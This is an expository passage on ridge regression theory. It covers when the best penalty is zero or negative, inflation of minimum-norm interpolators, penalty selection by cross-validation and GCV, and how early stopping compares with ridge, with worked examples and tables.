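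Several earlier results follow from this. If the features are isotropic, every Lᵢ is the same, so the two sides are equal without noise and the left side is smaller with noise. So the best penalty is zero without noise and positive with it. The same holds if the true coefficients have the same average size in every direction, whatever the feature variances, which agrees with Dobriban and Wager's formula λ* = γ/SNR. A negative optimum therefore requires both unequal feature variances and a signal that favours the high-variance directions.

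Wu and Xu studied strict alignment, in which features with larger variances also have larger squared coefficients. Without noise, the best penalty above the threshold is negative under strict alignment and positive when features with larger variances have smaller squared coefficients. Simulations with 300 examples and 600 features matched their formula. According to Patil and colleagues, Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco considered only non-negative penalties in a 2021 study and found that zero was best for a model with strong and weak features, if the signal was aligned and the noise was below a bound.

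The best penalty can be negative without strict alignment. In one example from Patil and colleagues, neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5, and the coefficient vector is the average of the highest-variance and lowest-variance directions. With γ = 10 and noise variance 0.01, the best penalty is more negative than Wu and Xu's conservative limit allows. Raising the noise variance to 1 reverses the inequality at λ = 0, so a small positive penalty beats no penalty.

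A negative penalty also only partly corrects for shrinking every direction by the same rule. In a noiseless aligned example with γ = 2, Wu and Xu found that ridge regression with the best weight for each direction had lower risk than ordinary ridge at its best negative λ.

### One strong direction and many weak ones

Kobak and colleagues found negative optimal penalties on some real data sets, in addition to the near-zero ones in the gene-expression data. They explained these results with a model in which every pair of features has the same correlation and all the true coefficients are equal. If the correlation is 0.1 and each feature has variance 1, all the signal lies in one direction with variance 0.9 + 0.1p, and the other p − 1 directions each have variance 0.9.

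The table gives approximate risks for this model with 100 examples, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, calculated from the single-equation formula. The last column gives the risk of the minimum-norm solution multiplied by the best constant, which is shown in brackets.

| Features p | Best penalty λ | Risk at best penalty | Minimum-norm risk | Rescaled minimum-norm risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
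| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.0171 | 0.0182 | 0.0145 (1.07) |
| 2,000 | −0.4 | 0.0127 | 0.0128 | 0.0076 (1.08) |
| 10,000 | −33 | 0.0064 | 0.0088 | 0.0024 (1.09) |

The best penalty crosses zero near 2,000 features, so having more features than examples is not enough to make a zero or negative penalty best. The minimum-norm fit captures about 92% of the signal at all three sizes, and its squared bias stays between 0.006 and 0.007. Its variance falls from 0.013 to 0.002 because the noise spreads over ten times as many weak directions. Accepting more variance in exchange for less bias reduces the error only when the variance is this low.

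Exact interpolation is close to harmless in the first two rows, where tuning lowers the risk by at most 6%. In the last row, the exact fit has lower risk than any positive penalty, but a negative penalty lowers the risk by another 27%. All these risks are tiny compared with the null risk of 1, so the reduction in total test error is only about 2%.

### Inflating the minimum-norm solution

*Shrinkage to Infinity* (Freeman, 2025) proposes multiplying the minimum-norm solution by a constant c greater than 1, which is the idea behind the last column of the table. A negative penalty also enlarges the solution, but unevenly. With 10,000 features and λ = −33, it enlarges the strong direction by 3% and a typical weak direction by 58%, although the weak directions contain only noise. Multiplying by 1.09 enlarges all directions equally and corrects nearly all of the 8% shrinkage in the strong one.

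Freeman studied Gaussian features with p/n growing without limit. In that regime the minimum-norm solution is on average close to (n/p)Σb₀, where Σ is the feature covariance matrix, b₀ is the vector of true coefficients and the average feature variance is 1. Each direction is thus learned in proportion to its variance, and all of them are learned too little. If no single variance is too large, inflation lowers the risk when

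Σcᵢ²μᵢ / Σcᵢ² > (1 + σ²/Σcᵢ²) · Σμᵢ²/Σμᵢ.

The left side is the average of the feature variances weighted by the signal, and the last factor on the right is their average weighted by the variances themselves. Isotropic features do not satisfy the condition whenever there is noise, so the traditional advice to shrink is correct for them.

The gain may vanish as the data grow, or it may remain a fixed fraction of the risk. It remains if a non-vanishing share of the signal lies in directions whose variance is of order p/n and the noise is not too large. In one restrictive case, Freeman sums minimum-norm fits to separate parts of the data and shows that the risk of this sum does not tend to zero, but the risk of its best multiple does. This result requires the signal to lie in directions of nearly equal variance, because a single constant cannot correct unequal shrinkage.

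The measured gains on real data are smaller. On a benchmark from Kobak and colleagues with 2,000 features, the best inflation had slightly lower error than the best negative penalty (p ≈ 0.03), and both beat the minimum-norm fit in every repetition. Inflation also helped on gene-expression data from 248 leukaemia samples with 12,625 features and 85 breast-tissue samples with 456 features, but it did not always beat negative ridge. It did not help on another data set from Kobak and colleagues, for which a positive penalty was best.

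### Less penalty is not a negative penalty

Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, report much larger gains from what they call negative regularisation, but these come mainly from lowering a penalty that was too high. They study small data sets with few features, where the sample covariance matrix has full rank. A negative λ is therefore stable, and the ridge criterion has a unique minimum, as long as λ stays above minus the matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

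In their first experiment, with 12 features, that limit was −0.021. Test error was 0.148 at λ = 0.05, 0.150 at λ = 0, 0.152 at λ = −0.005 and 0.477 at λ = −0.018. The negative penalties thus increased test error, as the theory predicts below the threshold.

Their later experiments start from a fixed positive penalty and choose an adjustment to it. One method could only raise the penalty, while the other could also lower it, though never to zero or below. On real feature matrices with simulated responses, the method that could lower the penalty had a root-mean-square error 7% to 50% lower than the other. The gain was greatest when noise was low and much of the signal lay in low-variance directions, because a positive penalty shrinks estimates most in those directions. This is good evidence that setting the penalty too high increases error, but it does not show that the best total penalty is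 negative, because ordinary tuning over positive values would have found the same fits.

The role of alignment is also reversed. Lowering an excessive explicit penalty helps most when the signal is in weak directions, but for the best penalty to be truly negative above the threshold, the signal should be in strong directions, so that the weak ones act almost purely as a penalty.

### Distribution shift

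The sign of the best penalty can also change under the two distribution shifts that Patil and colleagues studied. Covariate shift alters the covariance of the inputs, and regression shift alters the coefficients.

Covariate shift does not matter if the true coefficients have no preferred direction. The best penalty is then γ/SNR for any test covariance. Below the threshold it also cannot make the optimum negative. Above the threshold it can, even if the training features are isotropic. Let v be the variance of the test inputs along the true coefficient vector, divided by their average variance over all directions. The best penalty is negative if

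v > 1 + (σ²/r²)(γ/(γ − 1))³.

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, v must exceed 2.6 at γ = 2 but only 1.27 at γ = 10. On average, the minimum-norm fit recovers only a fraction 1/γ of the coefficients, and this underestimation matters more when the test inputs vary most along the direction it affects.

Regression shift can make a negative penalty best even below the threshold. In an example with γ = 0.5 and little noise, the test coefficients are twice the training coefficients. Least squares then gives estimates half as large as the test data require. A negative penalty reduces the test error by enlarging these estimates, and the best penalty is close to its lower limit.

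Patil and colleagues saw the best penalty change sign on MNIST, where the task was to predict a digit's value from its image. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits in the test data, 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. Removing these digits raises the average value to predict, which may be one reason less shrinkage helped.

### Fitting below the noise level

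Even with isotropic features and noise, where an exact fit is never strictly best, getting the lowest test error can require fitting the training data almost exactly. The training error of tuned ridge is (λ/t)² times its test error, and λ shrinks in proportion to the noise variance σ² as the noise falls. The training error therefore shrinks like σ⁴, much faster than the noise variance.

When γ = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 0.01, the best penalty is 0.004 and gives a training error of about 0.00004, 250 times smaller than the noise variance. Fitting the data exactly, with no penalty, raises the risk by less than 0.0001. A larger penalty that brings the training error up to the noise variance raises the risk from 2.51 to 2.53. This increase is under 1% of the risk but larger than the noise variance.

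*Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) extends the point beyond ridge regression. According to Simon and colleagues' summary, it proves that in Bayesian linear regression with low noise, any algorithm is suboptimal unless its training error is substantially below the noise level. The old advice to stop fitting once the training error matches the noise is wrong in this setting, because the model is missing much more signal than there is noise.

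Nonlinear random features can make a penalty of exactly zero better than any positive one. In *The Generalization Error of Random Features Regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) found that this happens when the noise is below a threshold. Their result assumes that the input consists of d uncorrelated variables and that the sample size n grows in proportion to d. In this setting the model can learn only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts as noise.

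The threshold follows from the implicit penalty. Apart from a constant, each random feature is a times a weighted sum of the inputs, scaled to have variance 1, plus a nonlinear remainder of variance h². With infinitely many features, the remainders act like the weak random features of the previous section. The minimum-norm fit approaches ridge regression on the d inputs with nλ = dh²/a². The best value of nλ is d/SNR, so no positive explicit penalty helps once

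SNR ≥ a²/h².

For ReLU features, a = 0.5 and h² ≈ 0.091, so the threshold SNR is about 2.75. The best explicit penalty is negative above this threshold and positive below it.

### Tasks that require an almost exact fit

Simon and colleagues derived a similar threshold for kernel ridge regression, the limit of infinitely many random features. They assume that the eigenvalues fall like i^(−α) and the squared target coefficients cᵢ² like i^(−β), with α > 1 and 1 < β < 2α + 1. A large β means that the target lies mostly in the directions the kernel learns first. If β = α, the target's coefficients in the kernel's own features are equal in size, so β > α is a form of alignment.

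The relative noise σ²_rel is the noise variance divided by E₀, the test error of the exact fit on noiseless data. The fitting ratio (training error divided by test error) replaces λ as the measure of regularisation, because the best λ usually shrinks as data grow, but the best ratio need not.

Let r = λ/t, the square root of the fitting ratio. A penalty uses up a share r of the n units of learnability, which leaves n(1 − r) for the target. The signal that the model misses then grows by a factor (1 − r)^(1−β). In return, the model fits less noise and unlearned signal by accident. Putting the two effects together gives, for large n,

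test error / E₀ = [(1 − r)^(1−β) + ασ²_rel] / [1 + (α − 1)r].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the equation in their Theorem 2 for the best r:

α − β − (α − 1)βr + α(α − 1)(1 − r)^β σ²_rel = 0.

If no r between 0 and 1 solves it, the best non-negative penalty is zero. Their Corollary 1 states that the best fitting ratio tends to zero exactly when

σ²_rel ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1)).

With α = 2 and β = 3, the right side is 1/2, so an exact fit is best if the noise variance is at most half of E₀. With α = 2 and β = 1.5, the right side is negative, so a positive penalty helps even without noise. The best r is then (α − β)/((α − 1)β) = 1/3, which gives a fitting ratio of 0.11. The table shows test errors in units of E₀ for α = 2.

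| β | Relative noise | Best fitting ratio | Error, exact fit | Error at ratio 0.01 | Error at ratio 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.06 | 5.00 | 4.76 | 5.33 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

In the first row interpolation is necessary, since a training error of only 1% of the test error raises the test error 12% above its minimum. At the threshold, in the second row, the same ratio raises it by less than 2%, though a ratio of 0.25 is still much worse than an exact fit. In the last two rows an exact fit is not optimal, but its test error is only about 8% to 9% higher than with the best penalty. Simon and colleagues also prove that, in general, a wrong fitting ratio r raises the test error, relative to its minimum, by at least ((α − 1)/α)² times the squared error in r, apart from a term that vanishes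 as data grow.

Interpolation is necessary here only if the penalty cannot be negative. Simon and colleagues note that when the inequality in Corollary 1 is strict, a negative penalty would generally do better. In the first row, the formula gives the lowest error at r = −1/3, 16% below that of the exact fit.

The theorem also requires the noise variance to shrink along with the error that remains without noise. If the noise variance is fixed, σ²_rel grows with the sample size and eventually passes any threshold. For β = 3, E₀ falls like 1/n², so a task with relative noise of 0.1 at 1,000 examples reaches the limit of 0.5 at about 2,200. Beyond that, a positive penalty is best. This is consistent with the earlier result that an exact fit to data with eigenvalues 1/k² and fixed noise never becomes benign.

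### Tests with convolutional kernels

Simon and colleagues tested whether real tasks meet the condition by running kernel ridge regression on three labelled image datasets, MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They used a convolutional neural tangent kernel, which describes an extremely wide image-recognition network whose internal features barely change during training. The model predicted ten numbers for each image, one per class.

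With the original labels, the best fitting ratio was close to zero on all three data sets, so almost exact interpolation was necessary for the lowest error. Adding Gaussian noise to the label vectors raised the best fitting ratio above zero, as Corollary 1 predicts, and a positive penalty helped. An extension to Fashion-MNIST gave the same pattern.

They also checked the formula itself, which requires α and β. The obvious way to estimate these, computing the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix and fitting a line on a logarithmic scale, is unreliable. On synthetic data with α = 1.1, β = 1.3 and 2,000 examples, it gave 0.90 and 1.37. They instead estimated α from how the trace of the inverse kernel matrix changes with n, and β from how fast the test error of the exact fit falls. On the same data this gave 1.13 and 1.30. Accuracy matters because the allowed noise depends on the difference between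 the two exponents. For the true values, the allowed noise is 1.8 times E₀.

On the image data, these estimates predicted the whole curve of test error against fitting ratio, with and without added noise. Each predicted curve was scaled to match the measured error of the exact fit, so only the agreement elsewhere is evidence for the estimates. The test error of the exact fit also kept falling as a power of n, with no sign of the plateau that label noise would cause. The original labels therefore contain very little noise relative to the remaining error, which is the main reason a positive penalty cannot help.

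The experiments added Gaussian noise, whereas real labelling mistakes assign an image to the wrong class, so the measured effect of noise may not carry over exactly to them. Simon and colleagues also tested only non-negative penalties, to match practice in deep learning. An almost exact fit beat a positive penalty on these tasks, but the experiments did not test whether a negative penalty would beat both.

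## Choosing the penalty from the data

The comparisons so far used the best ridge penalty for each problem. That penalty depends on the noise variance and the true coefficients, which an analyst does not know. In large samples, however, cross-validation finds a penalty whose risk is almost as low as that of the best one, even when the best one is zero or negative, provided that the examples are independent and future data come from the same distribution.

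### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and measures its error on the rest. The usual version splits the data into five or ten parts and holds out each in turn. Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, warn that the resulting error estimates can be badly biased when there are many features. For example, with 100 examples and 90 features, five-fold cross-validation fits only 80 examples at a time, which moves the model past the interpolation threshold. Cross-validation may still pick a good penalty if the analyst holds nλ fixed instead of λ, because with isotropic features the best nλ does not depend on n.

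Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one example at a time, so the aspect ratio hardly changes. Its error estimate is

loo(λ) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀb₋ᵢ)²,

where b₋ᵢ is the ridge solution without example i, computed with the same nλ. Taken literally, this requires n fits for every candidate penalty, but a shortcut needs only one.

Write the fitted values as Ly, with L = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ. Suppose we replace yᵢ by the leave-one-out prediction xᵢᵀb₋ᵢ and refit to all n examples. The solution is still b₋ᵢ, because it fits the altered example perfectly and was already the best compromise for the others. Changing yᵢ by some amount changes the i-th fitted value by Lᵢᵢ times that amount. Solving for the leave-one-out error gives

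yᵢ − xᵢᵀb₋ᵢ = (yᵢ − xᵢᵀb)/(1 − Lᵢᵢ).

The ordinary residual understates the error because the example pulled the fit towards itself, and Lᵢᵢ measures how strongly.

For an exact fit, the leave-one-out formula (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Lᵢᵢ) gives 0/0, since every residual is zero and every Lᵢᵢ is 1, but it has a limit as λ → 0. Let G = (XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹. The i-th residual is nλ(Gy)ᵢ and 1 − Lᵢᵢ is nλGᵢᵢ, so nλ cancels and the leave-one-out error is (Gy)ᵢ/Gᵢᵢ. Setting λ = 0 gives the shortcut that Hastie and colleagues present for the minimum-norm interpolator, with G = (XXᵀ)⁻¹.

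For the inputs (2, 1) and (1, −1) with responses 5 and 1, the exact fit is (2, 1). Here Gy = (1, 0) and the diagonal entries of G are 2/9 and 5/9, so dividing the first by the second gives leave-one-out errors of 4.5 and 0. Refitting without each example gives the same errors. Without the first, the minimum-norm solution is (0.5, −0.5), which predicts 0.5 instead of 5. Without the second, it is (2, 1), which predicts the second response exactly. The average squared leave-one-out error is about 10.1, although the training error is zero.

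### Generalised cross-validation

Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces each Lᵢᵢ by the average of them all. The sum of the Lᵢᵢ is the effective degrees of freedom, df, so the estimate is

gcv(λ) = training error / (1 − df/n)².

At λ = 0 it becomes n‖Gy‖²/(tr G)², where tr G is the sum of the diagonal entries of G. In the example with two data points this gives 3.3 instead of 10.1, because it uses the average of two very different values. With many examples the Lᵢᵢ are usually nearly equal, so the two estimates agree.

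GCV applies the earlier formula for the fitting ratio in reverse. In large samples, training error is (λ/t)² times test error, and 1 − df/n equals λ/t, so dividing training error by (1 − df/n)² recovers the test error. With 100 examples, 200 isotropic features, r² = 5, σ² = 1 and the best penalty of 0.4, the training error is about 0.24 and df is about 76. GCV divides 0.24 by (1 − df/n)², which is about 0.059, and gets 4.1. This matches the tuned risk of 3.11 plus the noise variance.

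### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 7 of Hastie and colleagues covers isotropic features and random coefficients with no preferred direction. As n and p grow in proportion, the penalty that minimises the leave-one-out error attains the same risk as the best penalty, λ* = γ/SNR. The best penalty is always positive in this setting, so the theorem does not show whether cross-validation can select interpolation when it is best.

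Patil, Wei and colleagues proved that the difference between the GCV estimate and the test error of the fitted model tends to zero, uniformly over any closed, bounded interval of penalties above −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest feature variance. This range includes zero and negative values whenever γ ≠ 1. Uniformity matters because the analyst picks the penalty with the lowest estimated error, so a large error in the estimate at any single penalty could mislead the choice. The same result holds for leave-one-out. Both results apply to the model fitted to the given training set, not to an average over training sets.

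Their assumptions are these:

- The response is linear in the features, with a coefficient vector of bounded length.
- The noise is independent of the features, has constant variance and has slightly more than four finite moments.
- The features are linear combinations of independent variables that also have slightly more than four finite moments.
- The variances along the principal directions stay between two positive constants as p grows.

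The proof shows only that the estimate and the risk converge to each other. This doesn't require a formula for the risk, so the coefficients can point in any direction. In a simulation with 6,000 examples and 12,000 correlated features, both estimates followed the true error closely whether the signal lay along the highest-variance direction, where the best penalty was negative, or the lowest-variance direction, where it was positive.

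The last assumption excludes many of the cases in which interpolation does well, such as the latent-space model, whose strong directions grow with p. Patil, Wei and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed. In *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, Shinkyu (2026) relaxed the linearity assumption, proving the same convergence when the mean squared nonlinear part of the response tends to zero.

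### What estimating the penalty costs

Shinkyu also measured the loss in simulations with a modest sample of 100 examples and between 10 and 4,000 equally correlated features. The signal variance was 10 and the noise variance was 1. This setting violates the assumption above because the highest feature variance grows with p. The table gives average test errors over 100 repetitions.

| γ | Best penalty | GCV | Leave-one-out | Minimum norm |
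|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.348 | 1.367 | 1.366 | 1.999 |
| 1.1 | 1.394 | 1.528 | 1.496 | 11.046 |
| 2 | 1.340 | 1.364 | 1.365 | 2.091 |
| 5 | 1.248 | 1.267 | 1.267 | 1.333 |
| 10 | 1.182 | 1.192 | 1.193 | 1.193 |
| 40 | 1.116 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 1.129 |

Away from the threshold, estimating the penalty raises test error by at most about 0.025. This slightly overstates the loss, because Shinkyu chose the "best" penalty on the test data. At γ = 40, the best penalty averaged −5.0 and the GCV choice averaged −4.5, so GCV also worked when the best penalty was negative.

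The loss is small because the error curve is flat near its minimum. In the isotropic example with 200 features, halving or doubling the best penalty raises the test error from 4.11 to only 4.16 or 4.17.

The exception is γ = 1.1, where GCV adds 0.13 to the error and leave-one-out adds 0.10. The average penalty that GCV chose, 0.92, was close to the best average of 0.95. A few bad runs probably explain the increase, since a penalty near zero gives an error of around 11, and one such run in 100 would add about 0.1 to the average. When Shinkyu added a nonlinear term to the response, GCV added 0.21 at γ = 1.1 and leave-one-out only 0.08, so leave-one-out looks safer near the threshold.

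Selection also becomes unreliable when there are few examples. The average of 20 squared normal errors has a standard error of about 32% of its mean, far more than the typical difference in error between two reasonable penalties. Much of this noise, though not all, is common to all penalties and cancels when we compare them. Patil, Wei and colleagues add that convergence may be slow when the best penalty is near zero.

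The number of examples needed to choose λ well depends on the strength of the signal. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* reports simulations with n examples, ten isotropic features, noise variance 1 and a squared coefficient length of only 10/n. The best λ was 1, but the leave-one-out choices were scattered between 0.001 and 5. Their risk was about 20% higher than with a rule that used the true length of the coefficient vector. This percentage gap was the same at 500 and 3,000 examples because the signal shrank as the sample grew. The absolute gap was only about 0.002 at 500 examples.

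### Correlated examples and shifted data

Leave-one-out works because the held-out example, like a future one, is independent of the training data. Correlation between examples breaks this condition. In an extreme case, a data set has 100 features and 200 rows, which are 100 distinct examples each recorded twice. As the penalty falls to zero, the model predicts every held-out row perfectly from its copy. The leave-one-out error and the GCV estimate both fall to zero, so λ = 0 looks ideal. But with as many features as distinct examples, the model is exactly at the interpolation threshold, where its risk is infinite.

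Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan analysed less extreme correlations in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024). They showed that ordinary GCV then estimates the wrong quantity, and derived a corrected version for noise that has the same correlations across examples as the inputs. The correction requires knowing those correlations, so it suits time series with a well-understood structure better than data with unknown duplicates or clusters. *ROTI-GCV* (2024) adapts GCV to data matrices whose singular values can follow any pattern but whose row space has a uniformly random orientation. It was tested on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

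Cross-validation fails for a different reason under distribution shift. It estimates the error on data like the training data, and the penalty that minimises that error can be far from the best one for the shifted data. In the earlier MNIST example with missing digits, cross-validation on training images of all digits would tend to select a positive penalty even where the best one for the test images was negative.

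The isotropic formulas can be used to estimate how much risk cross-validation adds when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. Suppose that γ = 10, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, and that the test inputs have four times their average variance along the true coefficient vector. Cross-validation on the training data chooses a penalty near 2, which gives a risk of 17.2 on the shifted data. The interpolator has a risk of 16.8, and the best penalty, about −3.5, gives 15.6. An analyst with some labelled examples from the new distribution can avoid this added risk by validating on them.

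### Two dips in the error curve

Even a perfect estimate of the error curve can mislead a search that assumes the curve has a single lowest point. As explained earlier, the curve can have two dips when features have very different scales. In the setting of *Regularization-wise double descent*, with many more examples than features, a feature with variance μ and true coefficient β contributes approximately

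μβ²λ²/(μ + λ)² + (σ²/n)μ²/(μ + λ)²

to the risk. The first part is bias and the second is variance, and the sum is lowest at λ = σ²/(nβ²).

In the paper's example, one feature has variance 1 and coefficient 1.5, and the other has variance 0.0225 and coefficient 10. They contribute equally to the signal, but their best penalties differ by a factor of 44. With σ²/n = 2, the formula gives a risk that, as λ decreases, falls to 3.19 near λ = 0.65, rises to 3.29 near 0.18, and falls again to 2.98 near 0.025. A search that starts from a large penalty and stops when the error rises would stop at the first minimum and miss the lower one. A grid that covers several orders of magnitude avoids this, though sampling noise can still make the two minima hard to tell apart. Giving each feature its own best penalty lowers the risk to 2.12.

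Yilmaz and Heckel found the same shape in neural networks. When they trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted, test error dipped twice, once at the penalties practitioners normally use and again at much larger ones, and the lowest error was about the same in both dips. ResNet-18, a standard deeper network, behaved similarly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the five-layer network showed a milder second dip even with clean labels.

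They also trained a two-layer network on data from a linear model and penalised the second layer more heavily than the first. This removed the bump and lowered the best error. But the analyst has to tune one penalty for each layer, which makes the search larger.

### Rules that avoid a search

Another approach is to estimate the noise and the signal and compute a penalty from them. Timmermans and Alvarez start from the error for new responses at the same training inputs. Setting its derivative to zero gives, on the scale used here,

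nλ = σ² Σ wⱼ / Σ wⱼ(vⱼᵀβ)², with wⱼ = sⱼ⁴/(sⱼ² + nλ)³.

The right side is the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared true coefficients. The largest weights go to directions where sⱼ² is about twice nλ, because changing the penalty matters most there. Since λ appears on both sides, the procedure starts with a guess for λ, computes the right side, and repeats with the result. Timmermans and Alvarez proved that this converges if the noise is small enough. The formula leaves out signal outside the row space, so it can never give a negative penalty.

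In practice σ² and β are unknown, so the procedure estimates them from a preliminary fit. The tests used synthetic data with coefficient vectors of length 1 and noise variance 1. With 100 examples and feature variances that followed a bell curve, the procedure's median test error was about 1.21 with 90 features, compared with 1.15 for the best penalty. With 190 features, the errors were 1.36 and 1.21, respectively.

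A harder test had 500 examples and 450 features whose variances fell evenly from 1 to almost 0. The best penalty gave a median test error of about 1.31, and the fixed-point rule gave 1.46. Plugging the same estimates into γ/SNR gave 1.93, and the default setting of a popular software library, nλ = 1, gave more than 5. Always predicting zero would give about 1.50, so the fixed-point rule achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. The preliminary fit used almost no penalty and produced coefficient vectors about four times too long, so the rule overestimated the signal and chose λ ≈ 0.22 when the best value was about 0.9.

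Timmermans and Alvarez did not compare their rule with cross-validation, which is a serious omission. The rule already requires a singular value decomposition, which gives the whole GCV curve with almost no extra computation. When p ≥ n, the rule even uses two-fold cross-validation to estimate the noise.

*A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* gives a closed formula for uncorrelated features of equal variance v:

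λ = tr(Ω)/(nvR²),

where Ω is the covariance matrix of the feature vector multiplied by the noise, summed over any correlations between examples. R is an upper bound on the length of the true coefficient vector, and the formula minimises the worst-case risk under that bound. An analyst with a prior can replace R² by the prior average of the squared length. The advantage over γ/SNR is that Ω allows for noise that is uneven or correlated over time. The disadvantage is that the data do not supply R, and the theory holds the number of features fixed as n grows.

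The ten-feature simulation set R to the true length, which favoured the rule. Two further designs used 500 examples with correlated features, correlated neighbouring examples and uneven noise. With unequal feature variances there is no closed formula, so the paper minimised the estimated worst-case risk over a grid, taking the bound R from the distribution that generated the coefficients. With 50 features, the rule and leave-one-out had nearly the same risk. With 300 features, leave-one-out was slightly better on average, even though it did not use that distribution. Such rules may help when the signal is very weak and the analyst knows its approximate size, but for overparameterised models there is little reason to prefer them to cross-validation.

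### Tuning the penalty or the model size

An analyst could also fit interpolators of many sizes and keep the one with the lowest leave-one-out error, computed with the shortcut at λ = 0, but this takes more computation than tuning a penalty for one large model. For a fixed set of features, one eigendecomposition of XXᵀ takes on the order of n³ operations, and each penalty then needs only two sums of n terms for GCV. Each new model size changes XXᵀ and needs a new inversion, again of order n³. With 1,000 examples, trying 100 penalties adds a few hundred thousand operations after the eigendecomposition, while trying 100 sizes adds about a hundred billion.

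Choosing the wrong model size also increases the risk more near the threshold. In the earlier example, with 100 observations and features in declining order of usefulness, the best overparameterised interpolator has about 275 features and a risk of 4.09. With 150 features the risk is 5.80, worse than predicting zero. Ridge regression on 200 features has a risk of 3.54 at its best penalty and about 3.6 at half or twice that penalty.

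As the same example showed earlier, the choice of features still matters when λ is tuned. When the features come in a meaningful order, the analyst should tune both λ and the number of features by computing a GCV curve for each of a few model sizes and taking the lowest point overall. When the features are random draws of the same kind, adding more never hurts a tuned model, so it is enough to tune λ for the largest model that is practical to fit.

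## Early stopping, weight decay and the size of neural networks

Analysts can avoid an exact fit by setting a ridge penalty or by stopping gradient descent before it converges. People who train neural networks often combine this early stopping with weight decay, a ridge penalty on the weights. For linear models, theory compares early stopping and ridge regression fairly precisely. Neural networks learn their features during training, and most of the evidence about them comes from experiments.

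### Two ways of shrinking a fit

When p > n, gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, as explained earlier. With a step size of η/n, each step closes a fraction ηdⱼ of the remaining gap along direction j, where dⱼ is the sample variance of the training inputs along that direction, so high-variance directions converge first. If the steps are small, the fit depends only on the training time t, which is η times the number of steps. The fraction of the minimum-norm coefficient that each method keeps along direction j is

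early stopping: 1 − exp(−tdⱼ)

ridge: dⱼ/(dⱼ + λ).

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) compares early stopping at time t with ridge regression at λ = 1/t. The two nearly agree in directions where the data have low variance but differ in high-variance directions.

| tdⱼ | Kept by ridge | Kept by early stopping | Ridge penalty with the same effect |
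|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 0.95/t |
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 0.58/t |
| 3 | 75% | 95% | 0.16/t |
| 10 | 91% | 99.995% | 0.0005/t |

Ali and colleagues show that the early-stopped fit exactly solves a ridge problem with penalty dⱼ/(exp(tdⱼ) − 1) in each direction j, as listed in the last column. Early stopping is therefore a form of weighted ridge regression, in which the training inputs set the weights and the strongest directions have almost no penalty.

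### How close early stopping comes to ridge

With x = tdⱼ, early stopping leaves a fraction exp(−x) of the coefficient unlearned. Ridge leaves 1/(1 + x), which is never smaller, so early stopping never has more bias than ridge in any direction. The variance of the fit grows with the square of the fraction learned. That fraction is at most 1.2985 times larger under early stopping, so its variance is at most 1.69 times that of ridge.

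Ali and colleagues show that stopping at time t gives a squared error in the coefficients at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t. The same bound applies to the prediction error at the training inputs, and both results hold for every stopping time, any β and any training inputs. For new inputs, they prove the bound only on average over coefficient vectors with no preferred direction. In that case, if both methods use their best settings, early stopping has between 1 and 1.22 times the risk of ridge.

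The gap is usually much smaller than these bounds allow. In a simulation with 500 examples, 1,000 isotropic features and r² = σ² = 1, the lowest risks of early stopping and ridge differed by 0.4%. In the earlier example with γ = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the large-sample formula gives a risk of 3.13 at the best stopping time, t ≈ 1.35, compared with 3.11 for tuned ridge and 3.50 for the interpolator. Stopping at t = 1/λ* = 2.5 gives 3.19, so although λ = 1/t is useful for proofs, it is not a good rule for choosing when to stop.

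### Why two recent papers seem to disagree

Wu and colleagues conclude that early stopping dominates ridge regression. For any linear problem in a broad class, some stopping time gives a risk within a constant factor of the ridge risk, and on some problems even the best ridge penalty does far worse than early stopping. Stark and Steinberger's *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a tuned penalty can be nearly efficient while early stopping can't.

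The two papers make different assumptions about the true coefficients. Stark and Steinberger treat them as random, with mean zero and no preferred direction. Tuned ridge is then the best possible benchmark, as explained earlier. Gradient descent matches it only when the non-zero dⱼ are all equal, because the ridge rule is optimal in every direction and the early-stopping rule can agree with it at no more than one positive value of dⱼ. Wu and colleagues allow any coefficient vector, including one that lies mostly in strong directions, for which a single ridge penalty is no longer ideal.

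Stark and Steinberger also measure success differently from Wu and colleagues. They ask whether early stopping reaches the benchmark exactly, so 3.13 against 3.11 counts as a failure, whereas Wu and colleagues count any fixed ratio as a tie. Wu and colleagues' constant depends on the tails of the features and on an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, and it can be larger than 1.69. The proof shows that early stopping satisfies the same upper bound as ridge in the earlier theory of implicit penalties, with 1/t in place of λ.

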